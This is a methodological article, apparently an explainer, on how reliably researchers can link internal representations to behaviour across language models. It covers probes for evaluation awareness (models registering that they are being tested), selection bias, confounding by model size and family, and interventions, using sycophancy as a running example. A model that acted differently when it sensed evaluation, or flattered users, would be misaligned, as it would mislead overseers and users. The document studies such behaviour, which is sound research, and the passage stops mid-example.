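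Noël repeatedly split the 400 texts in half and computed each framing pair's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for the full set of texts. Each framing pair therefore gives a reproducible trend across these four models, although the trend might not extend to a fifth.

Two directions built from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different framings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37.

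### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on choices such as which examiner or questions to use. It divides the variance in the scores among models, framings, texts and their combinations, and the models accounted for 0.8% of that variance.

For comparing models, a framing that raises every model's score equally does no harm. The damage comes from framings that raise some models' scores more than others, because they change the models' order. The reliability of a comparison is

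reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MF/k + V_MT/n + V_R/(kn))

where

- V_M is the variance between models that remains whichever framings and texts researchers use;
- V_MF is the variance from models reacting differently to different framings;
- V_MT is the variance from models reacting differently to different texts;
- V_R is the remaining variance;
- k is the number of framings and n the number of blocks of texts.

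Noël estimated a reliability of 0.018 for the usual design, which uses one framing and one sample of texts. Adding texts hardly helps, because V_MF is not divided by the number of texts, n. Even with unlimited texts, the reliability reaches only 0.021, which implies that V_MF is about 47 times V_M. Adding framings does reduce the contribution of V_MF, but as the number of framings, k, grows, the reliability only approaches 0.541 because the sample of texts is still limited.

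Adding framings alone cannot raise reliability for these four models to 0.80, a common standard. Their published scores span 0.102, but their averages over the 36 framings span only 0.023. About nine framings would be enough if the models really differed as much as their published scores do.

Published methods also leave out details that matter, such as which tokens to drop and how the prompt file marks line endings. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published description, and the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance. During the project, a change in line endings reversed the sign of one main result.

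The estimates come from only four models, so Noël repeated the experiment on two other families.

| Family | Sizes | Range of correlations with size | Positive | Variance due to model | Reliability with one framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

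(The reliability for Qwen2.5 is slightly lower here because Noël recalculated it to match the other rows.) Both signs appear in every family, and one framing is not enough for any of them. But reliability is about twenty times higher for OLMo-2 than for Qwen2.5, so the 0.018 figure does not apply to probes in general. For OLMo-2, ten framings would give a reliability of 0.80.

Another objection is that Noël may have chosen unusually varied framings. Noël replies that the correlations from both earlier studies fall inside the range of −0.988 to +0.939. This is a weak defence, since nearly every possible correlation falls inside that range. A better test would use framings collected from other researchers' studies.

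### A direction with no content

Noël also checked how high a meaningless direction would score. Manek's direction comes from questions that each appear with two answers, one labelled as evaluation and one as deployment. Noël changed only the labels, swapping them at random for each question, so the resulting direction could not represent evaluation. It still scored 70% to 116% as high as the published direction in four Qwen2.5 models. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on how the prompts were formatted.

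Much of this is due to the 400 texts. The evaluation texts are multiple-choice questions and the deployment texts are real users' requests, so they look quite different. A classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. Almost any direction that responds to format will also separate them to some extent, and choosing the best layer raises the score further. The scores therefore need a baseline well above zero, but Noël does not conclude that models fail to represent being tested.

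Chaudhary and colleagues' result held up better. Noël estimated how much each of their 15 models' scores could rise just from having several layers to choose from, and subtracted that amount. It was typically 30% of the reported score but only weakly related to model size, so the correlation between score and size fell only slightly, from 0.600 to 0.561. If we treat the 15 models as independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.561 runs from about 0.07 to 0.83.

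Noël could not repeat the check with meaningless directions because that would have required running all 15 models again. The study also used only one set of prompts to build its directions. It left out the Qwen models because their scores did not follow the trend and the authors suspected contamination (training on test material). In Noël's data, the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones under 18 of the 36 framing pairs. Contamination should show up under any framing, so an odd pattern under one set of prompts is not enough to diagnose it.

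### Low reliability and small samples

Unreliable measurements weaken correlations. If the errors in two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true values, then

r_observed = r_true · √(reliability_x · reliability_y)

If the true correlation is 1 and the behaviour is measured perfectly, a score with a reliability of 0.018 has an expected correlation with the behaviour of √0.018, or about 0.13. The expected correlation would be 0.51 with OLMo-2's reliability of 0.263, and 0.89 with a reliability of 0.80.

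This ceiling applies to claims about evaluation awareness in general. Most of what counts as error here is a model's stable reaction to a particular framing. If researchers measure the behaviour under the same framing, that reaction may affect the behaviour too. The errors would then be related and the correlation could exceed 0.13, but it would support only a claim about that framing.

The formula gives the expected correlation, but results from small samples can fall far from it. Among twelve models with no true relationship, the correlation is at least 0.5 in size about one time in ten. It has to reach 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the expected correlation is 0.13 and researchers publish only significant results, every published correlation is more than four times the expected size. Yarkoni (2009) argued that the combination of small samples and strict thresholds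 was the main cause of inflated correlations in studies that search the whole brain.

Manek's results show how unstable such correlations can be. Besides probing the models, Manek asked each one whether the 400 texts came from an evaluation. Across all 11 models, the probe's AUROC and the accuracy of the models' answers correlate at about −0.09. The correlation is about −0.73 across the six Qwen models and nearly +1 across the three Gemma models. The AUROC might relate to behaviour differently in each family, but with only six and three models, this is hard to distinguish from chance.

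### Choosing the best layer or feature

The attenuation formula helped to start a dispute in neuroscience. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that studies often reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality, which was higher than the reliability of the two measures should allow. For example, if the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.8, the correlation should not exceed about 0.75.

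They surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles to find out how they had obtained such results. They criticised the practice of first searching the brain for small regions whose activity correlates with the behaviour above some threshold. Researchers then average the activity of those regions and report how strongly that average correlates with the same behaviour in the same people. In the same year, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues criticised this as circular analysis. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* also calls it double dipping, because researchers use the same data both to choose what to test and to test it.

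Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake with layers and features. Suppose none of the candidates has any relationship with the behaviour across twelve models, and a researcher reports the one with the strongest correlation. If the candidates are independent, the median size of that correlation is:

| Candidates tried | Strongest correlation found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
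| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 32,768 | 0.92 |

Neighbouring layers are similar, so testing thirty layers usually amounts to fewer than thirty independent tests. Searching a dictionary of features is more likely to turn up a correlation by chance, because a dictionary has thousands of features to test.

Chaudhary and colleagues used a milder form of selection, choosing each model's layer by how well it separated the texts, without looking at the correlation with size. This inflates every model's score, but it distorts the correlation only if some models gain more than others, for example because they have more layers. It also makes the location of the best layer unreliable. Manek reported that the best layer is late in small models and early in large ones. When Noël resampled the texts, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%.

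In their commentary on the article, Nichols and Poline (2009) called its argument overstated and said that part of it was the familiar need to correct for multiple tests. *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009) describes the inflation as ordinary selection bias, not unique to brain imaging. Even if both points are right, selecting and testing a correlation on the same data still inflates it.

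The remedy is to select on one part of the data and test on another. Data splitting removes the bias because the selection no longer uses the test data (Viviani, 2010). For a between-model correlation, the researcher has to split the models, not just the prompts, because a feature that happens to be strong in the more sycophantic of the twelve models will probably be strong in them on other prompts too. Splitting twelve models in half leaves only six for the test. The researcher can instead keep all twelve by choosing the layer without using the behaviour, for example by how well it separates a different set of labelled texts.

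Noël's work shows why testing on held-out data is worthwhile. In an early version, Noël recommended leaving out the first and last layers because they behaved differently from the rest. When Noël tested this on new framings, the estimated effect on reliability had an interval from −0.283 to +0.244, which includes zero, so Noël withdrew the recommendation.

### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can match sparse-autoencoder features between models by training a separate dictionary for each model and pairing features that are active on the same text. When Ognev and colleagues did this across their four models, the activations of the best-matched features had a median correlation of only about 0.44. Even for two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starting points, the median was 0.77.

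They therefore trained one dictionary of 32,768 features for all four models. Each model has its own encoder, which turns activations into feature values, and its own decoder, which turns feature values back into activations. During training, they selected 128 features for each piece of text by combining the feature values from all four models. They first rescaled each model's values to the same total length, so that Gemma's large numbers would not dominate. Each model's features also had to help reconstruct the other models' activations. Half the time, they selected the features using only one model's values, so that the dictionary would also work when only one model was available.

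When features are selected separately for each model, the median correlation across models is 0.785. The shared dictionary explains 96.6% as much of the variance in activations as separate dictionaries do on average. Training partly rewards this agreement, so a model left out of the original training provides a more convincing test. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and fitted a new encoder and decoder for such a model. Its features agreed with those of the other models just as well.

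A shared dictionary therefore gives a reasonable way to match features between models, but it does not put their magnitudes in the same units. A correlation of 0.785 is compatible with values a thousand times larger in one model than in the other. To convert between models, Ognev and colleagues multiply by the ratio of the models' overall feature sizes. This again assumes that the models have the same overall amount of feature activity, so the conversion would remove any real difference in that amount.

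The same feature can also do different things in different models. Ognev and colleagues gave each feature an input score, for how well it captures patterns in the input text, and an output score, for how strongly it affects the model's output. Across pairs of models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 on average and the output scores at 0.48. So even if two models have the same value for the same feature, that value may affect one model's behaviour much more than the other's. The study used English text and four base models with one to two billion parameters and no further training. Agreement could be better or worse among the larger assistants that most behavioural studies compare.

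## Model size, shared ancestry and small samples of models

Even if all twelve models' deference scores were in the same units, the models would still differ in many other ways. Larger models have usually had more training data and more post-training (the fine-tuning that makes them assistants), and they do better on most tests. Like longer training on approval ratings, each of these differences can be a confounder, a common cause that raises both a representation score and a measure of behaviour.

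### What adjusting for size removes

The usual remedy is a partial correlation. The researcher predicts both the score and the behaviour from model size, normally the logarithm of the number of parameters, and correlates what is left over. In terms of the three ordinary correlations,

r_partial = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where x is the score, y the behaviour and z the log of size. If size correlates at 0.8 with both and the two correlate with each other at 0.64, the partial correlation is zero, because size accounts for the whole relationship.

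Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, distinguish two ways a training choice can make an internal measure correlate with an outcome. The choice may change the measure, which then changes the outcome, or it may change each of them separately. When the choice is model size, adjusting for it makes sense if size affects the representation and the outcome separately. If size affects the outcome by changing the representation, it is not a confounder, and adjusting for it discards the variation in the representation that size produced.

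For example, suppose larger models have a stronger deference representation (a correlation of 0.9), the representation makes models sycophantic (0.8), and size has no other effect on sycophancy. The partial correlation between the representation and sycophancy, controlling for size, is then 0.50. If the representation is measured by a noisy score with a reliability of 0.5, the score's raw correlation with sycophancy is 0.57 and its partial correlation is only 0.20. Size predicts the true representation better than the score does, so adjusting for size removes most of the relationship. A researcher who saw the correlation drop from 0.57 to 0.20 would probably conclude, wrongly, that size had confounded the result.

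Controlling for general capability is even riskier, because a model's benchmark average may depend partly on the representation under study. Adjusting for that average would then remove some of the effect the researcher is looking for.

### Twenty-one models and four measures of language sharing

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) applied several such controls to the same data. It examined whether models that represent different languages in a shared way also transfer skills better between languages.

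The researchers studied 21 base models (models without assistant training) with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. There were five each from the BLOOM, XGLM, OPT and Qwen3 families, plus SmolLM3. They fine-tuned every model on English examples of five tasks, such as reading comprehension and topic classification, and tested it on the same tasks in up to nine other languages. A model's transfer score is its average result over the five tasks.

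To measure sharing, they ran the models on 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages and computed four metrics:

- ILO (interlingual local overlap) finds each token's five nearest neighbours among tokens from all ten languages. It is high when the neighbours often come from several other languages.
- ANC (average neuron-wise correlation) takes one number in the activations at a time and correlates its values on sentences in one language with its values on their translations.
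- CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares overall geometry, that is, whether sentences that lie close together in one language also do so in another.
- λ fits a bell-shaped cloud to each language's tokens and counts the tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own.

| Metric | Correlation with transfer | Adjusted for size | Tasks with a significant correlation | Within-family test |
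|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | p = 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | p = 0.40 |
| λ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | p = 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | p = 0.93 |

Adjusting these rank correlations for model size changes them little, but the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much training a model has had. The Qwen3 models trained on about 36 trillion tokens and the OPT models on 180 billion. Measured as parameters times tokens, the smallest Qwen3 model had about 18 times as much training as the largest OPT model, though the OPT model has eleven times as many parameters. OPT's training text was also mostly English. When Holmström and colleagues left OPT out, the correlation fell to 0.78 for ILO and 0.64 for ANC.

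The within-family test controls for such differences between families. The researchers shuffled the transfer scores within each family 10,000 times and recomputed the correlation across all 21 models each time. ILO's real correlation stood out from the shuffled ones. Since the shuffling preserves every difference between families, this means ILO also orders models correctly within families.

Holmström and colleagues conclude that only ILO's correlation survives controls for size, family and task. But they applied the controls for size and family separately, and within a family size is the obvious rival explanation. Their published results make it possible to compare the two:

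| Rank correlation with transfer | BLOOM | OPT | Qwen3 | XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| ILO | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| ANC | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.70 |

In BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3, ranking the models by ILO gives the same order as ranking them by size, so the rankings can't show whether ILO predicts transfer better than size. The two orders differ only in XGLM, where size predicts transfer much better. The largest XGLM model has the lowest ILO in its family and the highest transfer score. ILO may still help to explain why families differ, but these data don't show that it predicts transfer within a family any better than parameter count.

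### A failed test is weak evidence of no relation

The within-family test for ANC gave p = 0.40, and Holmström and colleagues conclude that ANC's correlation with transfer comes from differences between families. A non-significant result from four families of five models each can't establish that. The correlation is strong in three of the families and has the opposite sign in the fourth, so the relationship between ANC and transfer may vary by family.

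The result also depends on what the test measures. The researchers' statistic is the correlation across all 21 models, which gives more weight to families whose members are far apart in the overall ranking. A researcher could do the same shuffling and use the average of the four within-family correlations instead. For ANC this average is 0.48, and shuffling would produce a value at least that high only about 3% of the time. (For ILO it is 0.70, which would occur less than 1% of the time.)

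ANC also correlates with transfer within single models. For each model, Holmström and colleagues correlated the metrics with transfer across the nine target languages. ILO's correlation was positive in 20 of the 21 models, with a median of 0.68. ANC's was also positive in 20, with a median of 0.77.

This supports a within-model claim about languages, since each data point is a language, not a prompt. Confounding is still a problem at this level, because a language with more training text will probably both overlap more with the others and get better results. The pooled association for ILO barely changed (from 0.73 to 0.70) when the researchers adjusted for word fragments that a language shares with English. They could not adjust for the amount of training text, because detailed proportions are public only for BLOOM. The 20 positive results out of 21 are also not independent confirmations,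 because all the models were tested on the same nine languages.

### How a narrow cone misled λ

In all these models, activations lie in a narrow cone, which raises the cosines between them. At the layers with the most sharing, the average cosine between the activations of random pairs of tokens ranges from 0.86 to 0.99. In some models, nearly all the remaining variation lies along very few directions.

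Before the clouds are fitted, the λ calculation keeps only the directions of greatest variation, enough to account for 98% of the variance. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, two directions out of 1,024 to 5,120 are enough. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language of a text from these two directions, and separately from the discarded directions. Where λ was high, probes on the two directions did no better than chance, while probes on the discarded directions were right 96% to 99% of the time. The clouds overlap because the directions that distinguish the languages are removed before fitting.

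In XGLM, the variance is spread over hundreds or thousands of directions and λ is close to zero. XGLM-4.5B and OPT-6.7B both have a λ of 0.03, but their transfer scores are 0.55 and 0.41. A between-model correlation of 0.52 for λ is therefore weak evidence about sharing, because it largely reflects which families concentrate their variance.

ILO uses the full activations, and subtracting the average activation first changed it by at most 0.010 in any model. The researchers also attribute CKA's poor results to the cone. This is less convincing, because they centred the activations before computing CKA, which removed any shift common to all sentences.

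### How many independent models there are

Models from one family share architecture, training data and a tokenizer, so a fifth Qwen3 model adds less information than a first model from a new developer. Survey statisticians have a formula for this, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to Leslie Kish. If n observations come in groups of average size m, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the effective sample size is

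n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 21 models come from five families, with an average of 4.2 models per family. If the correlation within families is ρ = 0.8, they provide as much information as 21/(1 + 3.2 × 0.8), or about 6, independent models. Holmström and colleagues say the effective number is closer to five.

A ρ of 0.8 is realistic here, since the intraclass correlation by family in their published figures is about 0.84 for transfer and 0.85 for ILO. Strictly, the formula applies to an average. For a correlation, grouping matters only to the extent that both variables cluster, so the product of the two intraclass correlations replaces ρ. This gives 6.4, which is hardly different.

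If the 21 models were independent, the 95% interval around ILO's correlation of 0.90 would run from about 0.77 to 0.96. With an effective sample of six, it runs from about 0.33 to 0.99. Adding more sizes of the same five families would not help much, because with a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.8 the effective sample can never exceed 5/0.8, or 6.25.

Models from different families resemble one another too, since developers use much of the same public text and the same benchmarks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine language models used as graders had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. These figures describe errors on shared items, so they do not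 apply to a plot of model averages, but they give reason to doubt that even five families provide five independent cases.

Some researchers account for model families in their regressions. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, gives every family its own intercept and its own slope for model size, and warns that confidence intervals are too narrow otherwise. This works best with many families. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups for the usual corrections, and says that with only 11 to 20 models, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with very few independent groups to describe the models they tested and not to generalise to others.

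### Family trees

Giving each family its own intercept treats all members of a family as equally related. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B is much closer to Qwen3-8B than to Qwen3-0.6B, and only a family tree can represent that difference.

Biologists have the same difficulty with species. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that two traits can correlate strongly across forty species merely because the species descend from two ancestors that happened to differ in both traits. His method, independent contrasts, works up the tree:

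1. Take two closest relatives and subtract one's values from the other's, for both traits. These differences arose after the two split, so they are independent of the rest of the tree.
2. Divide the differences by the square root of the total branch length between the two, since a longer separation allows larger differences.
3. Replace the pair with an estimate of their common ancestor, and repeat until only the root is left.
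4. Correlate the resulting contrasts. There is one fewer of these than there are species.

Suppose two fine-tuned copies of base model A have scores and behaviours of (2, 3) and (3, 2), and two copies of base model B have (8, 9) and (9, 8). The ordinary correlation across the four models is 0.95. The contrasts are (1, −1) within each pair and (6, 6) between the two ancestors. If all branches are equally long, the correlation corrected for shared ancestry is 0.85. The corrected correlation falls to zero if the branches leading to the base models are 17.5 times as long as those leading to the copies. The large difference between A and B then counts as a single case, and it is offset by the two pairs of copies, where the higher score goes with the lower behaviour value.

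Linguists have adopted these methods because related languages aren't independent either. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that intercepts for language families ignore the structure inside each family. When the family tree is uncertain, researchers can repeat the analysis on many plausible trees. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021), which studies how much vowels and consonants help distinguish words, computed its tree-corrected correlations on 1,000 such trees.

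Several groups have built family trees of language models. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) compared the outputs of 111 open and 45 closed models. Its trees captured known relationships well, and the distances between models helped to predict benchmark results. *LLM DNA* (2025) used a standard tree-building method from biology and largely recovered known lineages, such as the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, without using release dates. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tested its method on five small trees made by repeated fine-tuning, so their true structure was known.

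This work traces ancestry or predicts performance. Nobody seems yet to have used such a tree to correct a correlation between a representation and a behaviour, and there are several obstacles:

- Trees built from outputs are partly built from behaviour, so using them to correct a correlation with behaviour is somewhat circular. Developers' records of which model came from which would be better.
- Developers sometimes merge two models or train one on another's answers, and a tree has no place for a model with two parents.
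- Felsenstein's basic method assumes that traits are equally likely to drift up or down. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, found that when a licence, language or task changes between parent and child, the changes mostly run in one direction.

Related models resemble each other more in some behaviours than in others. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) found that knowledge and complex reasoning stay close to the parent model's, while fine-tuning and merging substantially change instruction-following. The same set of models could therefore count as more independent cases in a study of sycophancy than in one of factual knowledge.

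### Fourteen variants of two families

Small samples are a problem even if the models are independent. The correlation needed for p < 0.05 is 0.75 with 7 models, 0.58 with 12, 0.53 with 14 and 0.43 with 21. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares 15 models and reports a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation when the true correlation is near zero. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish strong agreement from none, but not from moderate agreement.

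Comparisons between subgroups are even harder. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) illustrate this in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*. They used 272 Taiwanese university students' answers to seven psychological questionnaires, which together measure 16 traits. They gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to predict that student's answers to the others. They compared the correlations between traits in the model's predictions with those among the real students. In their behavioural measure, a slope above 1 means that the model exaggerates the human correlations.

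For the representation score, they computed a direction for each trait by contrasting high and low scorers. They measured how well the cosines between these directions matched the human correlations over all 120 pairs of traits. The resulting number for each model, which they call its geometry, ranged from about zero to 0.66.

The 14 variants are the base and instruct (assistant-trained) versions of seven model sizes from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

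| Variants | Number | Correlation of geometry with exaggeration | p | Needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 0.68 | 0.008 | 0.53 |
| Instruct | 7 | 0.90 | 0.006 | 0.75 |
| Base | 7 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

These results don't establish that the relationship exists in instruct models but not in base models. A significant correlation in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the groups differ, and Hsu and colleagues report p = 0.064 for the difference between 0.90 and 0.17. With seven models, the 95% interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.67 to 0.82. The geometry values for the base models were also all 0.14 or lower, so there was very little variation with which to detect a correlation.

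Controlling for size leaves the overall correlation at 0.69. Post-training is a more serious alternative explanation, because instruct variants exaggerate more than their base versions (by 0.22 on average, p = 0.011) and the larger ones also have much stronger geometry. When Hsu and colleagues controlled for both size and instruct status, the correlation fell to 0.55, short of the about 0.58 needed for significance with two controls and 14 variants.

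The base–instruct pairs are more informative than the adjustment because both members of a pair share the same initial training. Assistant training raised the geometry score by an average of 0.46 in pairs with at least 7 billion parameters, but by only 0.02 in smaller pairs. In both groups, the instruct variants exaggerated the human correlations more than the base models did. Qwen 14B Base also had a slope of 1.28 with a geometry score of only 0.13. So models can exaggerate these correlations without this geometry, at least as the researchers measured it.

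The effective-sample-size formula would reduce the sample only slightly here, because family accounts for hardly any of the variation between models. Both families range from small models to large ones, and the instruct variants' average slopes are similar (about 1.03 for Qwen and 0.91 for Llama). But two families are still too few to show that the relationship holds in a third, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge.

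### A synthetic check on the probe

Hsu and colleagues also asked whether the exaggeration is already present in the activations. For nine of the models, they trained probes to predict the students' answers from the activations just before the model responds, and computed the same slope from the probes' predictions. The probe slopes ran from 1.38 to 1.77 and the behavioural slopes from 0.52 to 1.53. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.91 across the nine models.

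The probe might cause some of this exaggeration. To test this, the researchers generated artificial data for 272 people, with exactly the human correlations between traits. They turned the data into vectors the same length as real activations, added noise and trained the same kind of probe. An unbiased method would give a slope of 1. The slopes were 1.03 to 1.11 with the least noise and 1.39 to 1.56 with the most. Much of the apparent exaggeration in the activations could therefore come from the probe.

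They then estimated the expected inflation for each real model and subtracted it. The adjusted slopes, from −0.09 to 0.66, still correlated with behaviour at 0.88. However, the noise estimate came from a different analysis, of how reliable each model's trait directions were, and it gave Qwen 14B Instruct, one of the larger models, a much smaller correction (1.11) than Qwen 3B Instruct (1.48). Larger instruct models also exaggerate more in their behaviour, so a correction that shrinks with size would itself help preserve the correlation, which makes the 0.88 less reassuring.

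The artificial data are still a good idea for any between-model study that uses probes. If noisier activations inflate a score, models that represent the concept equally well can get different scores because their activations differ in noise.

### Varying one training choice at a time

Researchers who train their own models can avoid much of this confounding by varying the training settings systematically. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues did this with image classifiers to find which measures of a trained network predict its generalization gap, the amount by which it does worse on new images than on its training images. They chose seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, gave each three values and trained a network for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Including repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks and compared over 40 measures.

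An ordinary rank correlation over all the networks can mislead, as in the reversal among networks of different depth. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed the correlation within small groups of networks that differ in one setting only. They averaged the results for each setting, and then averaged over the seven settings. A hypothetical measure that perfectly tracks depth and is otherwise random scores 0.362 overall, but only 0.11 on this controlled average. Real measures varied too:

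| Measure | When only depth varies | All networks together | Controlled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness (scaled to the weights) | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Path norm | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Fisher–Rao metric | −0.55 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Spectral bound | −0.91 | −0.54 | −0.43 |

Sharpness, which measures how easily small changes to the weights spoil the network's answers, did best. In theory, a higher spectral bound should go with a larger gap, but it went with a smaller one.

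Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) also changed one setting at a time but objected to the averaging. A theory that explains generalization should correctly predict whether each change it covers improves or worsens generalization, and an average can hide a change for which the theory's prediction is always wrong. They compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting, trained each from ten random starting points, and recorded how often each of 24 measures correctly predicted which network would generalize better. Every measure's prediction was wrong every time for at least one change.

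That standard is severe, since a single failure among many comparisons is enough for a measure to fail it. The results for each setting are more useful. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but nearly all had trouble with depth. Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which the two networks differed by no more than chance. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained, so a study that kept them all would mostly have scored the measures on noise.

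Changing one setting at a time rules out the other settings as confounders, but the setting that changes can still be one, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Dziugaite and colleagues use a simple linear classifier to show how a measure can track an outcome without affecting it. The length of the classifier's learned weight vector can track its error rate across datasets because both depend on how cleanly the data separate, but doubling that length after training doesn't change any of the classifier's predictions.

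Later work is more pessimistic about generalization measures. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) responds to Jiang and colleagues, and *Position* (2025) argues that many of these measures are fragile.

Few researchers can afford to train thousands of language models, but a smaller version of the design is practical. In the sycophancy study, researchers could make several copies of one base model that differ only in how long they train on approval ratings. Other sets of copies could differ only in the amount of training data or in the wording of the ratings. If the deference score and sycophancy rose and fell together under all three changes, a separate common cause would be less plausible than it is for twelve existing models. Randomly assigning the fine-tuning would strengthen the design. Holmström and colleagues likewise call for controlled training runs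 that keep the architecture fixed and vary the mix of languages.

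## What interventions inside a model add

Even controlled training runs can't show that a representation produced a behaviour, because training also changes much else in the model. Changing the activations directly is a more specific test, since the weights and the prompt stay the same.

### Four causal structures behind one correlation

Suppose the twelve models' deference scores correlate with their sycophancy at 0.8. At least four causal structures could produce that figure:

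- **The representation drives the behaviour.** Later layers use the deference direction, and a higher value makes the model more likely to endorse the user's error.
- **Training data drives both.** Approval ratings strengthen the deference direction and, through separate changes to the weights, make the model sycophantic.
- **The representation is a by-product.** One computation produces the sycophantic answer and also leaves a trace along the deference direction, which no later layer uses. Walsh and Barkett call such representations epiphenomenal.
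- **The measured and causal features overlap.** Later layers use another direction, perhaps one for avoiding conflict, that points partly the same way as deference.

Ablation means removing the measured direction or switching off a whole component. The four structures predict different results under steering, ablation and retraining:

| Structure | Steering | Ablation | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
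| Representation drives behaviour | Behaviour changes | Behaviour falls | Training that lowers only the score also lowers the behaviour |
| Training data drives both | No change | No change | Fewer approval ratings lower both; other training can change either alone |
| By-product | No change | No change | Training that alters the shared computation changes both; training that erases the trace lowers only the score |
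| Overlap | Behaviour changes, but less than along the causal direction | Behaviour falls only partly | Score and behaviour can separate, depending on which direction the training alters |

Steering and ablation can't show whether a feature and a behaviour are correlated because of shared training data or because the feature is a by-product, but scores for individual prompts can help. A by-product should rise and fall with the behaviour from prompt to prompt, whereas shared training data could raise a model's average scores for both without linking them on individual prompts.

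Overlap between the measured direction and the causal one is the easiest structure to mistake for a direct cause, because adding the measured direction also adds some of the causal one, as happened when the plausibility direction steered judgements of validity. Ablating the measured direction has less effect. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.5 and the activations lie along the causal direction, ablation removes only a quarter (0.5²) of the causal component.

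### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), sort interpretability claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three levels, and evidence from one level does not by itself justify a claim at a higher one. Their example is refusal:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
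|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: replacing those activations changes the refusal rate | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a given change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on this run | It would work on other prompts |

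A researcher can run a model twice on one prompt, with the same random seed, and alter the activations in only one run, whereas nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. Joshi and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about the simplest counterfactual claims when they consider such claims largely unverifiable without further assumptions or controlled data. Claims about why the model complied in the first place are harder to verify, because they depend on what else in the network the researcher holds fixed.

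Steering a behaviour is different from finding how the model represents a concept. If adding a vector reliably makes a model more honest, the vector can be used to control honesty, but it might mix several concepts or work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Similarly, changing a component may be enough to change a behaviour even if the model can produce the behaviour without that component.

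In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half were judged to have wording that could suggest more than the method had established. That count depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as causal, which not every researcher intends. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, instead checked whether papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the ten papers in their first audit had a section on these assumptions, and they found the same gap in a second audit of 30 papers.

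A between-model correlation is an observation in which each data point is a whole model. The difference claim is a counterfactual about how sycophantic model A would have been if its deference representation had been like model B's.

### How much of a gap the representation accounts for

Suppose model A has a deference score of 2 and endorses 20% of users' errors, while model B has a score of 6 and endorses 60%. A researcher steers A until its average score is also 6, and A then endorses 30%.

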